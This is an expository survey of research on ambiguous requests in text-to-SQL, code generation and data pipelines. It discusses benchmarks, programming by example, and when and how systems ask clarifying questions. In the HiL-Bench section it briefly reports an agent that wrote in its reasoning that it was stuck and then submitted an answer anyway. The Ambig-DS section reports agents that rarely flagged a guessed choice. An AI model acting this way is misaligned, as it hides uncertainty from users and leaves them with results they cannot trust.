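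The benchmarks AMBROSIA and ABISS use "vagueness" differently, so their results for "vague" questions are not comparable. In AMBROSIA, the term includes phrases that could refer to more than one part of the database. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "required experience" in a table with both minimum and preferred years. In ABISS, "lexical vagueness" means a word without a clear boundary, such as "recent".

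### How common is ambiguity?

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* reports that SpecFix, a 2025 tool that rewrites unclear programming tasks, found actionable ambiguity in 43.58% of the task descriptions it examined from published benchmarks, even though those descriptions were meant to be clear.

SpecFix generates several programs from a description and uses differences in their behaviour to find the part that needs rewriting. Programs can also differ because one has a bug, so the 43.58% may include clear descriptions of difficult tasks. The approach also misses an ambiguous description if all the programs follow the same interpretation.

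Other estimates vary widely, and none is much use without its definition. Bhaskar and colleagues cite earlier work that found up to 87% of queries on a Stack Exchange database underspecified, and other work that found ambiguous column names in 11% of queries. The 11% covers only one kind of ambiguity, while "underspecified" can cover almost any unstated choice. Jin and Zhu's figure for BIRD, about 16%, comes from auditors looking for faults in an answer key.

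### Do models notice?

Sullutrone and colleagues tested eight open models. When the models were told only that questions might be answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable, they produced at least one clarifying question in 67% of conversations about ambiguous requests. This fell to 41% when they first had to identify the exact problem and then rely on their own diagnosis, but rose to 99.5% when they were given the correct diagnosis. The models could evidently produce clarifying questions but often failed to detect that one was needed. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, and the ABISS questions exclude those with a dominant reading, whose ambiguity is probably the easiest to overlook.

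Coding agents show a similar gap. In ClarEval, the questions in GPT5-Coder's first reply covered 87% of the main points that experts considered necessary, but only 66% of the missing technical requirements. GPT5-Coder scored best on both measures.

A system can use disagreement among sampled programs as a warning that a request is ambiguous, even if the model doesn't recognise the ambiguity. In July 2026, Richter and Papadakis measured how often that warning fails to appear.

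They sampled programs one at a time, ran each on the benchmark's test inputs, and grouped together programs that gave the same output on every input. They stopped sampling as soon as a second group appeared. If ten programs in a row fell into the same group, they called this *semantic collapse*. Collapse is harmless if the programs are correct, but *detrimental* if they all fail the benchmark's tests.

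Ten matching programs don't rule out another reading. If a model chose the less common reading 5% of the time, all ten samples would still take the usual one about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). More generally, after k matching samples, one can be 95% confident that the chance of the next one differing is at most:

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

This is 26% for ten samples and 11% for 25. Reducing it to 1% takes about 300 samples per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

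One study used versions of MBPP with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. Disagreement between programs became more common on average, but all ten programs still matched on 50% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. On 23% to 55% of all tasks, the ten programs matched and were all wrong.

Not all of these failures were misreadings. On the much harder LiveCodeBench problems, 18% to 32% of the original descriptions led to detrimental collapse, and making them vaguer barely changed the rate. Presumably the models made the same problem-solving mistakes with either version. With a contradictory description, a model also cannot reliably tell which requirement the benchmark will enforce.

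Disagreement among a model's samples is a good reason to check a request, but a request may be unclear even if the samples agree, so agreement is poor evidence of clarity. Richter and Papadakis simulated a system that asked a question only when its samples disagreed. With GPT-4.1-mini, the system returned a wrong program without asking a question on 11% to 50% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Drawing more samples helps only if the model occasionally produces the intended reading.

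The grouping also depends on the test inputs. A system that tests "remove duplicates" programs only on lists without repeats will put programs for both readings in one group.

### Can a vaguer prompt produce better code?

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, from April 2026, appears to complicate the case for precise requests. The study altered task descriptions by using vaguer words, deleting one requirement, or adding typing and formatting errors. Ten models each wrote one program per version, and the tests stayed the same.

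On HumanEval, deleting a requirement lowered the share of programs that passed by an average of 11.8 percentage points, and making the wording vaguer lowered it by 7.1. On LiveCodeBench, the drops were only 0.9 and 0.2 points. The paper attributes the difference to repetition in LiveCodeBench descriptions, whose constraints, worked examples and input formats can supply information missing elsewhere. That is plausible, but the models also failed most LiveCodeBench problems even with the original descriptions, so their scores had less room to fall. The score of GPT-5-mini, which was originally the highest, fell by four points when a requirement was missing.

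The average changed little because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Across the ten models, vaguer wording turned 411 failures on LiveCodeBench into passes and about 430 passes into failures. The researchers argue that precise details can lead a model to reproduce a memorised but unsuitable solution. In one problem about the shortest route through a set of cities, a model subtracted the length of the longest road instead of the longest path. It wrote the right program after the researchers deleted the upper limit on road lengths. They suggest that the limit had prompted the wrong formula.

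This explanation came from reading the programs afterwards, and the paper's other figures make it less convincing. The paper's totals imply that typing and formatting errors, which were not supposed to remove any information, turned 296 failures into passes, compared with 294 for deleted requirements. Many borderline programs may simply change whenever the prompt does.

The 47 problems that improved "consistently" are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each improved in at least two models and got worse in none. But if each model's improvements were scattered at random over the 1,055 problems, about 58 problems would improve in two or more models with vaguer words, and the study found 69. With a deleted requirement, about 31 would improve by chance, and the study found 27. With vaguer words, 15 problems improved in three or more models, compared with about six expected by chance, so some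 of the explanations may be right, but problems of borderline difficulty would produce the same pattern. The authors call the study exploratory and say controlled experiments are needed to establish the cause. For now, the study gives users little reason to leave out a requirement they care about.

### Accepting several answers

A benchmark can avoid penalising reasonable interpretations by storing a gold query for each one. Saparina and Lapata measure *recall*, the share of these gold queries that a system finds, and *AllFound*, the share of ambiguous questions for which it finds every one. If a question has two gold queries and the system finds only one, recall is 50% and the question doesn't count towards AllFound.

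The best model in the 2024 tests, Llama 3 70B, had 31% recall on ambiguous questions but found all the readings for only 1.9% of them. When it answered a scope question correctly, it treated each gym separately more than 80% of the time. These models are now very old, but the scores show why the marking rule matters. If a benchmark accepted any one valid query, a system could get full marks by always choosing the most common reading, and every user who meant something else would get the wrong answer.

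Storing every possible answer works only when there are few of them. "Recent orders" could mean orders from the last seven days, eight days or any other period. The number of possible answers also multiplies when a request contains several ambiguities. Four independent choices with two options each give 16 possible queries, and BIRD-INTERACT tasks have 3.9 ambiguities on average. *ARCS* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for including at most one ambiguity per question, with two or three interpretations.

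### Listing the assumptions

An alternative is to return one query with a list of its assumptions. For four choices, the user then reads four lines instead of comparing 16 queries. In the shop example, the assumptions might be that the total includes pending orders, covers the calendar year, ignores refunds and leaves out orders with no recorded amount. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* proposed something similar for the unrequested changes that an Ansible program makes to a computer.

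Checking a query for assumptions can work even when every sample agrees, because the assumptions are visible in a single query. Huo and colleagues had their annotators mark a possible ambiguity wherever the reference query rounded a number, removed duplicates, replaced a missing value or used a left join. A program could find some assumptions by searching generated queries for the same operations. It would also have to notice when these operations are absent, for instance when a query uses an ordinary join instead of a left join.

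A language model could list the assumptions instead, but it may omit one that it did not identify as a choice. A complete list could also be too long to read. It could be shortened by running the query under each alternative and showing only the assumptions that change the result. For example, the list might show that excluding pending orders would lower the total from $48,210 to $45,900. But if the shop has no pending orders yet, the list would omit that assumption, even though it would affect the total once there are some.

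## How is correctness defined for data transformations?

A data transformation takes one or more tables and produces a new one, for instance by putting dates into a single format, merging two customer lists or adding up sales by month. Several transformations run in sequence form a *pipeline*. As with queries, a transformation is correct if it produces the table the user wants on every permitted input. But with raw data, it is often unclear which inputs are permitted and which table the user wants.

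Raw files seldom come with declared rules. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a registration table whose first rows contain dates such as "2024/02/14", while row 10,000 contains "February 15 2024". A program based only on a sample of the table will fail on the second format.

The output table often doesn't exist yet, and its best layout depends on what the user will ask of it. *EcoTable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five files from an online retailer. A question about an order's daily tracking requires linking orders to delivery steps through a table of past revisions. A question about delivery fees requires splitting entries such as "Regular (Version 1)" into a service type and a version. An engineer who fixed the layout before hearing these questions could easily have prepared for neither.

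### A join that repeats rows

Many mistakes in a pipeline cause no failure and leave a table that looks reasonable. Suppose a shop has two orders, one for $60 with two items and one for $40 with a single item. A pipeline joins the orders to their items:

| Order | Amount | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | Lamp |
| 1 | $60 | Bulb |
| 2 | $40 | Clock |

Every row is true, since order 1 did cost $60 and did include a bulb. But the amounts add up to $160, though the shop took only $100. The pipeline should have added up the order amounts before joining the orders to the items.

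*Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) describes a join that inflates two figures at once. One table records revenue per customer, sales channel and date, and another records units sold per customer, product and date. A report joins them on customer and date. If a customer used two channels and bought three products on one day, the join produces six rows, so the report triples that day's revenue and doubles the units. Database engineers call this a *fan trap*. The finished report still has the expected one row per customer and date, so the error can't be detected from its layout.

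### Specifying a transformation by example

In *programming by example*, the user fills in a few rows of the output and the system searches for a program that produces them. The best-known system is FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) explains the method. Gulwani had noticed that people on Excel help forums mostly described their tasks with examples, and that the experts who answered often needed several attempts over several days.

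Suppose a user types "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". FlashFill searches a small language of text operations for programs that give this output. The *version space* is the set of programs in that language that agree with all the examples E so far:

V(E) = {P : P(x) = y for every example (x, y) in E}

The table shows three of the programs that fit the Lovelace example, and what they do with other names.

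| Program | Ada Lovelace | Grace Hopper | Ada King Lovelace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First initial and last word | A. Lovelace | G. Hopper | A. Lovelace |
| First initial and second word | A. Lovelace | G. Hopper | A. King |
| The letter A and last word | A. Lovelace | A. Hopper | A. Lovelace |

Each new example rules out the programs that don't fit it. "G. Hopper" rules out the program that always prints an A, but it is consistent with both the program that keeps the last word and the one that keeps the second. Those two differ only on longer names, so adding ten more two-word names would not show which one the user wants.

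Version spaces grow very large. Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, describe a user who turns "Roger" into "Mr. Roger". FlashFill finds over 1,000 ways to copy the "r" of "Mr." from the name and over 10,000 ways to copy "Roger", which makes more than ten million combinations. FlashFill stores the options for each part separately instead of listing the combinations. When the user gives another example, it keeps only the options that work for both examples.

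### Ranking the programs that fit

FlashFill fills in the rest of a column after one example, so it has to choose among the programs that fit that example. Gulwani's original ranking mostly preferred simpler programs. Singh and Gulwani point out that simple ranking rules conflict. In "Mr. Roger", the "r" of "Mr." should be fixed text, although the same letter occurs in the name, but when "Mark Sipser" becomes "M.Sipser", the "M" should come from the name. They therefore trained a ranking on tasks whose intended results they knew. On more than 175 tasks from help forums and the Excel team, the average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 to 1.48, and one example was enough for 74% of the tasks.

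The ranking saves the user work by assuming they want what most people want. A ranking that favours the last word would suit most lists of English names but fail someone who wants only the first of two Spanish surnames. That user would have to notice the mistake and correct a row.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) ranks Python programs by their probability under a language model. The system queries the input whose output is expected to give the most information about the intended program. It stops when a group of programs that behave alike on a sample of inputs has more than half of the probability. On CodeARC, a benchmark for this kind of task, accuracy was up to 22 percentage points higher than for an agent that relied on the language model alone.

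The exact version of this procedure provably returns the wrong group only if that group started with a higher probability than the right one and fits every answer the user gave. Suppose that after the Lovelace example, the model assigns 70% probability to programs that keep the last word and 20% to those that keep the second. The system stops immediately, without asking about a three-word name.

As a safeguard that didn't depend on the ranking, Gulwani's prototype ran every program in the version space on every row and highlighted any cell where they disagreed, so "Ada King Lovelace" would stand out. This check covers only the rows already in the spreadsheet. One colleague used the prototype to pick out visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder. The resulting program checked whether the address had six slashes, which was true of all the picture pages and no others, rather than whether it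 contained the word "pictures". A page stored directly in the folder would have had five slashes, so the program could have missed it in later data.

### Asking for a table in ordinary language

A user can also describe the table in words. PrepBench, from May 2026, tests this with 306 tasks from Preppin' Data, a weekly series of exercises for people learning the data-cleaning tool Tableau Prep. Each exercise includes the input tables, written instructions and the finished output, which let the researchers work out which choices the instructions had left open.

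Xu and colleagues first needed code that reproduced each output. An AI agent that could see the output wrote and revised the code, and succeeded on 57.3% of the tasks. The researchers completed the rest by hand. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each request to spell out the unclear parts. To test a rewritten request, the researchers had GPT-5.1-Codex generate code from it without seeing the output. If the result was wrong because the request was still ambiguous, they revised the request. They recorded each ambiguity with the original wording, the clarified wording and the relevant lines of code. They acknowledge that an ambiguous request could pass the test if the model guessed correctly.

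Nearly half of the ambiguities (48.5%) concern cases that the instructions don't settle. For example, suppose shipping costs $5 for fragile items and $3 for orders of $100 or more. These rules give no price for a sturdy $50 order and two prices for a fragile $150 order. Another 34.7% involve undefined concepts, such as an "average price" that might or might not be weighted by quantity. The remaining 16.8% concern which column to use or how to match two tables.

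GPT-5.1-Codex scored highest, producing the expected table for 85.3% of the rewritten requests. On the original requests, it did so for only about 29%, or 54.9% when it could question a simulated user. Asking questions therefore made up less than half of the difference, even though the simulated user could look up every answer in the ambiguity records or the reference code. Models were worst at asking how to match two tables, because they often treated their own choice of columns as the user's intent.

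Current models would probably score higher, but among the ten tested, the one best at coding had the largest gap in scores between original and rewritten requests (56 points), and the smallest gap was 27 points. A model can't use coding skill to determine which of two reasonable options the user wants. Like a gold query, the expected table resolves each ambiguity in only one way.

Messy inputs caused separate problems in over a third of the tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex gained ten points when it could scan the full tables before writing code, while two weaker models did worse. Scanning can reveal two date formats in one column, but not whether the user wants to keep the later of two conflicting records.

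### When the task itself is unclear

In data science, the desired output may be a table of predictions. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, took fully specified prediction tasks, removed one piece of information from each and kept the original scoring. This makes it possible to measure how much the missing information lowers the score.

In 51 tasks, the researchers hid which column to predict. One task was originally to predict the number of bicycle rentals, in a column called `count`. They renamed the column `val_1`, added a decoy called `val_2` and changed the instruction to "predict value". The decoy contains the same values in a different order, and in most tasks the remaining data predicts it about as well as it predicts the real column. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

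| Agent's model | Score, full task | Score, ambiguous task | Score, one question allowed | Wrong column, ambiguous task | Wrong column, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |

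An agent that guesses between two equally plausible columns will be wrong about half the time, so the error rates aren't surprising. It is more worrying that at most 4% of the agents' final answers flagged the choice in a way that would let a user correct it. In the other cases, the user would have received a valid file of predictions, possibly for the wrong quantity.

In another 61 tasks, Stoisser and colleagues removed the scoring rule, so an agent might not know, for example, whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. Scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09, and letting the agent ask one question recovered nearly all of the loss. A language model with access to the missing information answered the questions, so a real user's answers would probably help less. Names like `val_1` also remove clues that real data usually contains. The results don't show how often real tasks are ambiguous.

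### Checking the pipeline without a finished table

A user can check whether a pipeline treats rows consistently even without a reference output. The *grain* of a table is what one row stands for, such as one order or one item in an order. For an ordinary table, Karayannidis defines the grain as a key with no unnecessary columns. Once someone declares the grain of the input tables, fixed rules determine how each operation changes it, and an algorithm can apply them across the pipeline without reading any data.

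In the shop example, joining orders to items changes the grain from one row per order to one row per item. The amount belongs to an order, so summing it over items is an error. The check finds this error even if every order in today's data has only one item, in which case an ordinary test passes.

But the columns alone don't determine the grain, so someone has to declare it, and the declaration can be wrong. If the shop manager who mistakes repeated sales for typing errors declares that each combination of customer, product and date occurs only once, a pipeline that deletes real sales would pass the check. A grain check also can't establish whether "revenue" should include pending orders, because the table has one row per order either way. It can show where a join might lose customers who have no orders, but not whether it will, since that depends on the data.

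*Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) applies the same rules while the pipeline is being built. An engineer or AI agent assembles the pipeline from operations with declared effects, and the system rejects combinations that would produce the wrong grain. The specification can also include business rules, such as "revenue excludes pending orders". The AI agent supplies evidence, sometimes a formal proof, that the pipeline satisfies the specification. A person validates the specification itself, because a proof doesn't cover a rule that nobody stated. One company already uses the tools, but the evaluation is unfinished, so it isn't yet known how many errors they prevent.

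A simpler check compares totals before and after each step. If orders worth $100 go into a join and $160 comes out, the join has repeated some rows. If $60 comes out, it has dropped the $40 order. Like metamorphic testing, this doesn't require anyone to know the right final figure. But someone has to decide which totals should stay the same, because a step that removes cancelled orders ought to lower revenue. The check also can't detect pending orders that the pipeline wrongly included from the start, because their value passes through every step unchanged.

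Comparing several pipelines can expose such a choice, unless they all make the same one. The system in Li, Zhou and colleagues' *Data Agents* (2026) tries several candidates on sample data and selects the most promising. If the candidates treat pending orders differently, selecting one automatically hides the difference from the shop owner, the person who can resolve it. Showing the owner the rows where the candidates' outputs differ, as Gulwani's prototype did, would be more useful.

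The system can also translate the pipeline back into plain language. An owner who meant completed orders only would spot the mistake in "Add up completed and pending orders." The manager with the mistaken belief about duplicates would see nothing wrong with "Keep one copy of each identical row," because it describes what the manager asked for. If a language model writes the translation, it may describe what the code was supposed to do instead of what it does.

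Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by translating code into a workflow, a sequence of labelled steps such as "filter" and "join" that a computer can also run. If the workflow and the code give different tables, the translation is wrong. In a small study, 16 people with experience of data preparation judged whether six pipelines were correct, seeing three as code and three as workflows. They were right 85.4% of the time with workflows and 72.9% with code, a difference of only six judgements out of 48. Four of the six pipelines were faulty, so rejecting all six would have scored 67%. The translation isn't reliable yet. Given correct code, the best model produced a correct workflow 67.7% of the time, although most of the failures were workflows that wouldn't run, which a user would notice.

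## When should a system ask the user, and what should it ask?

A list of assumptions lets the user correct a query after the system has written it, but the system could also ask the user beforehand. A question takes the user's time but may prevent a wrong result, so it is worth asking when the expected loss from guessing outweighs that time.

### Ask or guess

Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. A wrong result would take the user 10 minutes to rework, and answering a question would take 1 minute. If the system guesses the more likely reading, it is wrong 20% of the time, so guessing leads to an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes of rework. Answering a question takes only 1 minute, so the system should ask.

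In general, let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. The system should ask when:

(1 − p) × L > c

The break-even probability is p = 1 − c/L, which is 90% in this example. If the system is more than 90% sure of a reading, it should go ahead. If a mistake wastes 100 minutes, perhaps because the program deletes customer records, the break-even probability rises to 99%.

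A wrong guess wastes less time if the user notices it early. If the system states its assumption and the user then catches three out of four mistakes, losing 2 minutes on each, guessing takes 0.2 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10) = 0.8 minutes on average, slightly less than asking. The rule also assumes that the user answers correctly. If 10% of answers are wrong and the system takes them at face value, asking takes 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, the same as guessing without stating the assumption.

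The hardest number to estimate is p. If a system samples ten programs that all behave alike, it may estimate p at close to 100% and never ask the user, but Richter and Papadakis found that such agreement is often misleading.

### Choosing the question

When a request has many readings, a good question rules out as many as possible. A yes-or-no question does this best when each answer fits half of the remaining readings (the version space). With 16 equally likely readings, four such questions are enough, whereas asking about one reading at a time could take 15. If some readings are more likely than others, the question should split the total probability evenly between the two answers.

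A concrete case can split the version space if the candidates produce different results for it. For "remove duplicates", the system can distinguish the two readings by asking whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 2, 3, 4].

Concrete cases are also easier to answer, because the user only has to judge one result and doesn't need the words to describe how the readings differ. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes programmers trying to understand a task about an "increasing contiguous subsequence". One participant struggled to ask what the phrase meant until they tried the numbers 1, 2, 4, 1 and asked whether the answer was 1 × 2 × 4. Participants who had already seen test cases found it easier to explain what confused them.

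The disadvantage is that each answer covers only one case. The system learns about other inputs only by discarding the candidates that got that case wrong.

### Asking about tests

Fakhoury and colleagues built TiCoder, a system that asks users about tests. In one of their examples, a function must return true if a string contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The string "aa_bb" clearly qualifies, but the request doesn't settle whether "aa_bb_cc" does. TiCoder works as follows:

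1. The user describes the function and gives its name and inputs.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests.
3. The system runs every test on every program and records the results.
4. It ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the programs, and shows the user the best one.
5. The user says whether the test should pass or fail, or that the function doesn't need to handle this input. In one version, a user who rejects a test can also supply the right output.
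6. The system discards the programs that contradict the answer.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until it runs out of tests or reaches a limit on questions.
8. It returns the remaining programs, starting with those that pass the most generated tests, along with the tests the user approved.

The score in step 4 is the size of the smaller group of programs divided by the size of the larger one. If five programs pass a test and five fail, the score is 1. If nine pass and one fails, it is 1/9, and if all ten pass, it is 0. When every program accepts "aa_bb_cc", the score therefore gives no reason to prefer a question about it. If the user happens to see that test and rejects it, however, the rejection rules out every candidate and shows that the system has to start again.

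The first question helps most. In a simulation on the MBPP benchmark, GPT-4's top program was correct on 67% of tasks with no questions, 82% after one pass-or-fail question and 84% after five. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* reported a similar pattern for an earlier version of TiCoder with OpenAI's Codex model: accuracy rose from 48% to 70% after one question and 85% after five. Both simulations used the benchmark's reference solutions to answer the questions, so these figures are upper limits.

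Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with 15 programmers from Microsoft and universities. For each of three tasks, a participant had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. Participants who saw all five at once succeeded 40% of the time. Those who first judged two tests, which removed some of the faulty programs, succeeded 84% of the time. They also reported less mental effort, 28 instead of 45 on a 100-point scale, and took about as long. When participants had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 40% for those who saw all five programs at once.

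The researchers had chosen tests that each removed at least one faulty program, so participants who judged the tests correctly had only three or four programs left to compare. That made the task easier, but it would raise the success rate of random guessing only from 20% to 25–33%, so it can't explain the whole improvement. The more important limitation is that participants knew what the program should do. The interviewer explained the task to anyone who was unsure, and nobody could edit the request. The study therefore shows that tests help programmers recognise code that meets a known intent, but not how well tests help someone who has never programmed, or a user who hasn't yet decided what they want.

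### When missing data hides the choice

A system may seem to have no reason to ask if two readings of a request give the same result on the current data. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a shop with three completed orders, worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order with no recorded amount. SQL's `SUM` ignores missing values, so the total is $100 whether or not the query includes pending orders. The table shows what happens if the missing amount turns out to be $0 or $50.

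| Reading | Missing amount is $0 | Missing amount is $50 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | $100 | $150 |
| Completed orders only | $100 | $100 |

AskWise treats each of the four combinations of a reading and a repaired database as a hypothesis, and runs queries to find their answers. It asks about a choice only if it has a *relevance certificate*, meaning two remaining hypotheses that differ only in that choice and give different answers. AskWise can ask whether pending orders count because the answers in the right-hand column differ ($150 and $100). It can also ask for the missing amount because the answers in the top row differ ($100 and $150).

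An *answer certificate* exists when all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer. If the owner says that only completed orders count, both remaining hypotheses give $100, so AskWise can return that total without asking for the missing amount.

AskWise chooses between relevant questions using EC2 ("equivalence class edge cutting"), a criterion from 2010. In EC2, an edge connects every two hypotheses that give different answers. A reply removes an edge when it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses, and the best question is the one whose reply is expected to remove the most edges. This avoids questions that would distinguish hypotheses without changing the answer.

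In the revenue example, three lines connect the $150 hypothesis to the others. Asking whether pending orders count removes all three if the owner says no and two if the owner says yes, for an average of 2.5 if both replies are equally likely. Asking for the missing amount also removes 2.5 on average, so the two questions get the same EC2 score. The owner can decide whether pending orders count in a moment, but might have to phone a customer to find the missing amount. Liang and colleagues treated every question as equally burdensome.

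The system also has to decide how many queries to run before asking the user anything. Liang and colleagues compared several policies on 120 generated sales tasks, each with 16 hypotheses and a yes-or-no answer.

| Policy | Queries run | Questions asked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one query and return its answer | 1 | 0 | Wrong in 580 of 1,920 trials |
| Ask about every choice, then run one query | 1 | 4 | Always right, but 79% of questions were irrelevant |
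| Run every query before choosing a question | 16 | 0.81 | Always right |
| Ask once a question is certain to be the best by EC2 | 13.80 | 0.81 | Always right |
| Ask as soon as any question has a relevance certificate | 13.18 | 0.84 | Always right |

Waiting for the best question takes 0.62 more queries per task and saves 0.025 questions, or only about one question in every 40 tasks. It is therefore worthwhile if avoiding one question justifies running about 25 extra queries. When a query takes a fraction of a second, avoiding an interruption to the user probably does justify that many.

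### Should readings that agree today count as the same?

*Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) takes the opposite approach to hidden differences. In its system, AIR, one language model proposes the most likely reading of a request and another must find a different one. AIR turns each reading into SQL and runs it. If two readings return the same result on the current data, AIR drops one of them. Otherwise, it shows the user both results.

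For example, the request "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas" could apply the price to both kinds of business or only to the wellness programs. The first reading returns two rows and the second returns six. AIR describes both readings, gives their results and asks which one the user meant. The user can see that the second result includes four more spas without having to analyze the grammar of the request.

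In the shop example, AIR would find $100 under both readings, so it would not ask about pending orders. Not asking is fine for a one-off total, but riskier if someone will reuse the query or fill in the missing amount later.

Liang and colleagues tested how easily a change in the data could expose a difference between two queries that had returned the same results. They used AmbiQT questions in which two columns fit the same phrase, swapped two values in one of the columns, and ran both reference queries again. All 1,206 eligible pairs had returned matching results on the original data, but 424 (35%) returned different results after the swap. The researchers chose the swap mechanically and tested only one type of ambiguity, so the share of real corrections that would matter could differ from 35%.

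Both systems depend on a language model to propose the readings, and neither can ask about the user's intended reading if the model doesn't propose it. AskWise's answer certificate guarantees the right answer only if the candidates include the intended query and the true state of the data, and the user answers truthfully. In a sample of 155 AmbiQT questions, the two models that Liang and colleagues tested failed to propose about 30% of the reference answers. AIR found 82% of the reference readings on AMBROSIA when its model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had access to the full database, and 76% when it had only the table structure.

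### What coding agents do when they may ask

Coding agents usually decide for themselves whether to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each issue, removing details such as error messages, and also played a user who could see the original issue. The paper mentions ClarifyGPT (2023) as earlier work on resolving ambiguous code requests with clarifying questions.

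The agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions mentioned it. When told that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56% of the shortened issues and 8% of the full ones. When told that questions were critical to success, it asked about 82% of the shortened issues and 3% of the full ones. The same change in instructions raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's rate on shortened issues from 19% to 90%, but the model also asked about 36% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either instruction.

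Agents solved up to 74% more of the shortened issues when the researchers required them to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full issues. It got nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder with fewer questions, about four per issue rather than six, because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the shortened issues were missing more technical detail than naturally vague ones usually are.

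Agents often discover what is missing only after they have started work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, therefore hid three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD. A database task might refer to "quick pit stops" without specifying how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask for help at any time, but a simulated colleague supplies the missing fact only if the question is about one of the gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had to ask without looking at it.

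The benchmark measures recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that concern a gap. It combines them into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for a score of 14.5%. The table shows the results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of the agent's three attempts was correct.

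| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9% when it had to ask. An agent must fill every gap to solve a task, which makes the success rates look especially poor. An agent with an 80% chance of asking about each gap would fill all four gaps in a task only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Still, the GPT models had low recall, meaning they missed most of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

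Newer models do far better. In May, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) reported in *HiL-Dynamics* that the best agents still scored about 30% across both kinds of task. On the current leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, about twice Claude Opus 4.6's 38.3. These scores may not be directly comparable with the papers' figures, because the leaderboard doesn't label them and Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 24% of the tasks in the original paper.

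Agents can also improve their understanding by asking follow-up questions. In Li and colleagues' ClarEval tests, GPT5-Coder clarified 66% of the missing technical requirements in its first reply and had clarified 95% by the end of a longer conversation. It needed an average of 1.5 turns to clarify each requirement, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

### Training models to ask

Developers can reward a model for asking useful questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained the model Qwen3 32B by adding 0.3 to its reward for each question about a gap and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, they added a further reward based on the share of gaps the model had found. Training improved the model's questions and its success rate on new tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, although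 each test set had only 30 tasks.

This reward implies its own ask-or-guess rule. Ignoring the final reward, a question with probability q of being useful earns 0.3q − 0.1(1 − q) on average, which is positive when q is above 25%. The final reward for finding gaps further encourages asking. The researchers chose these numbers, and a busy user might prefer a model that asks less often.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a much smaller model, CLARITI, to write questions before a separate agent starts coding. They first removed different kinds of information from 700 issue descriptions to see how much each kind mattered. Error details seemed to matter most, but the estimates were too imprecise to rank the categories with confidence. They also compared questions that the original issue could answer with ones it couldn't. A user can usually say which version of Python they have,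 but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's internal components run.

CLARITI's reward favours questions that are about important information and that a user could answer. It discourages generic questions and ones the issue already answers. The table shows results on 250 shortened issues, all with the same coding agent.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
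|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but the agent sees the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

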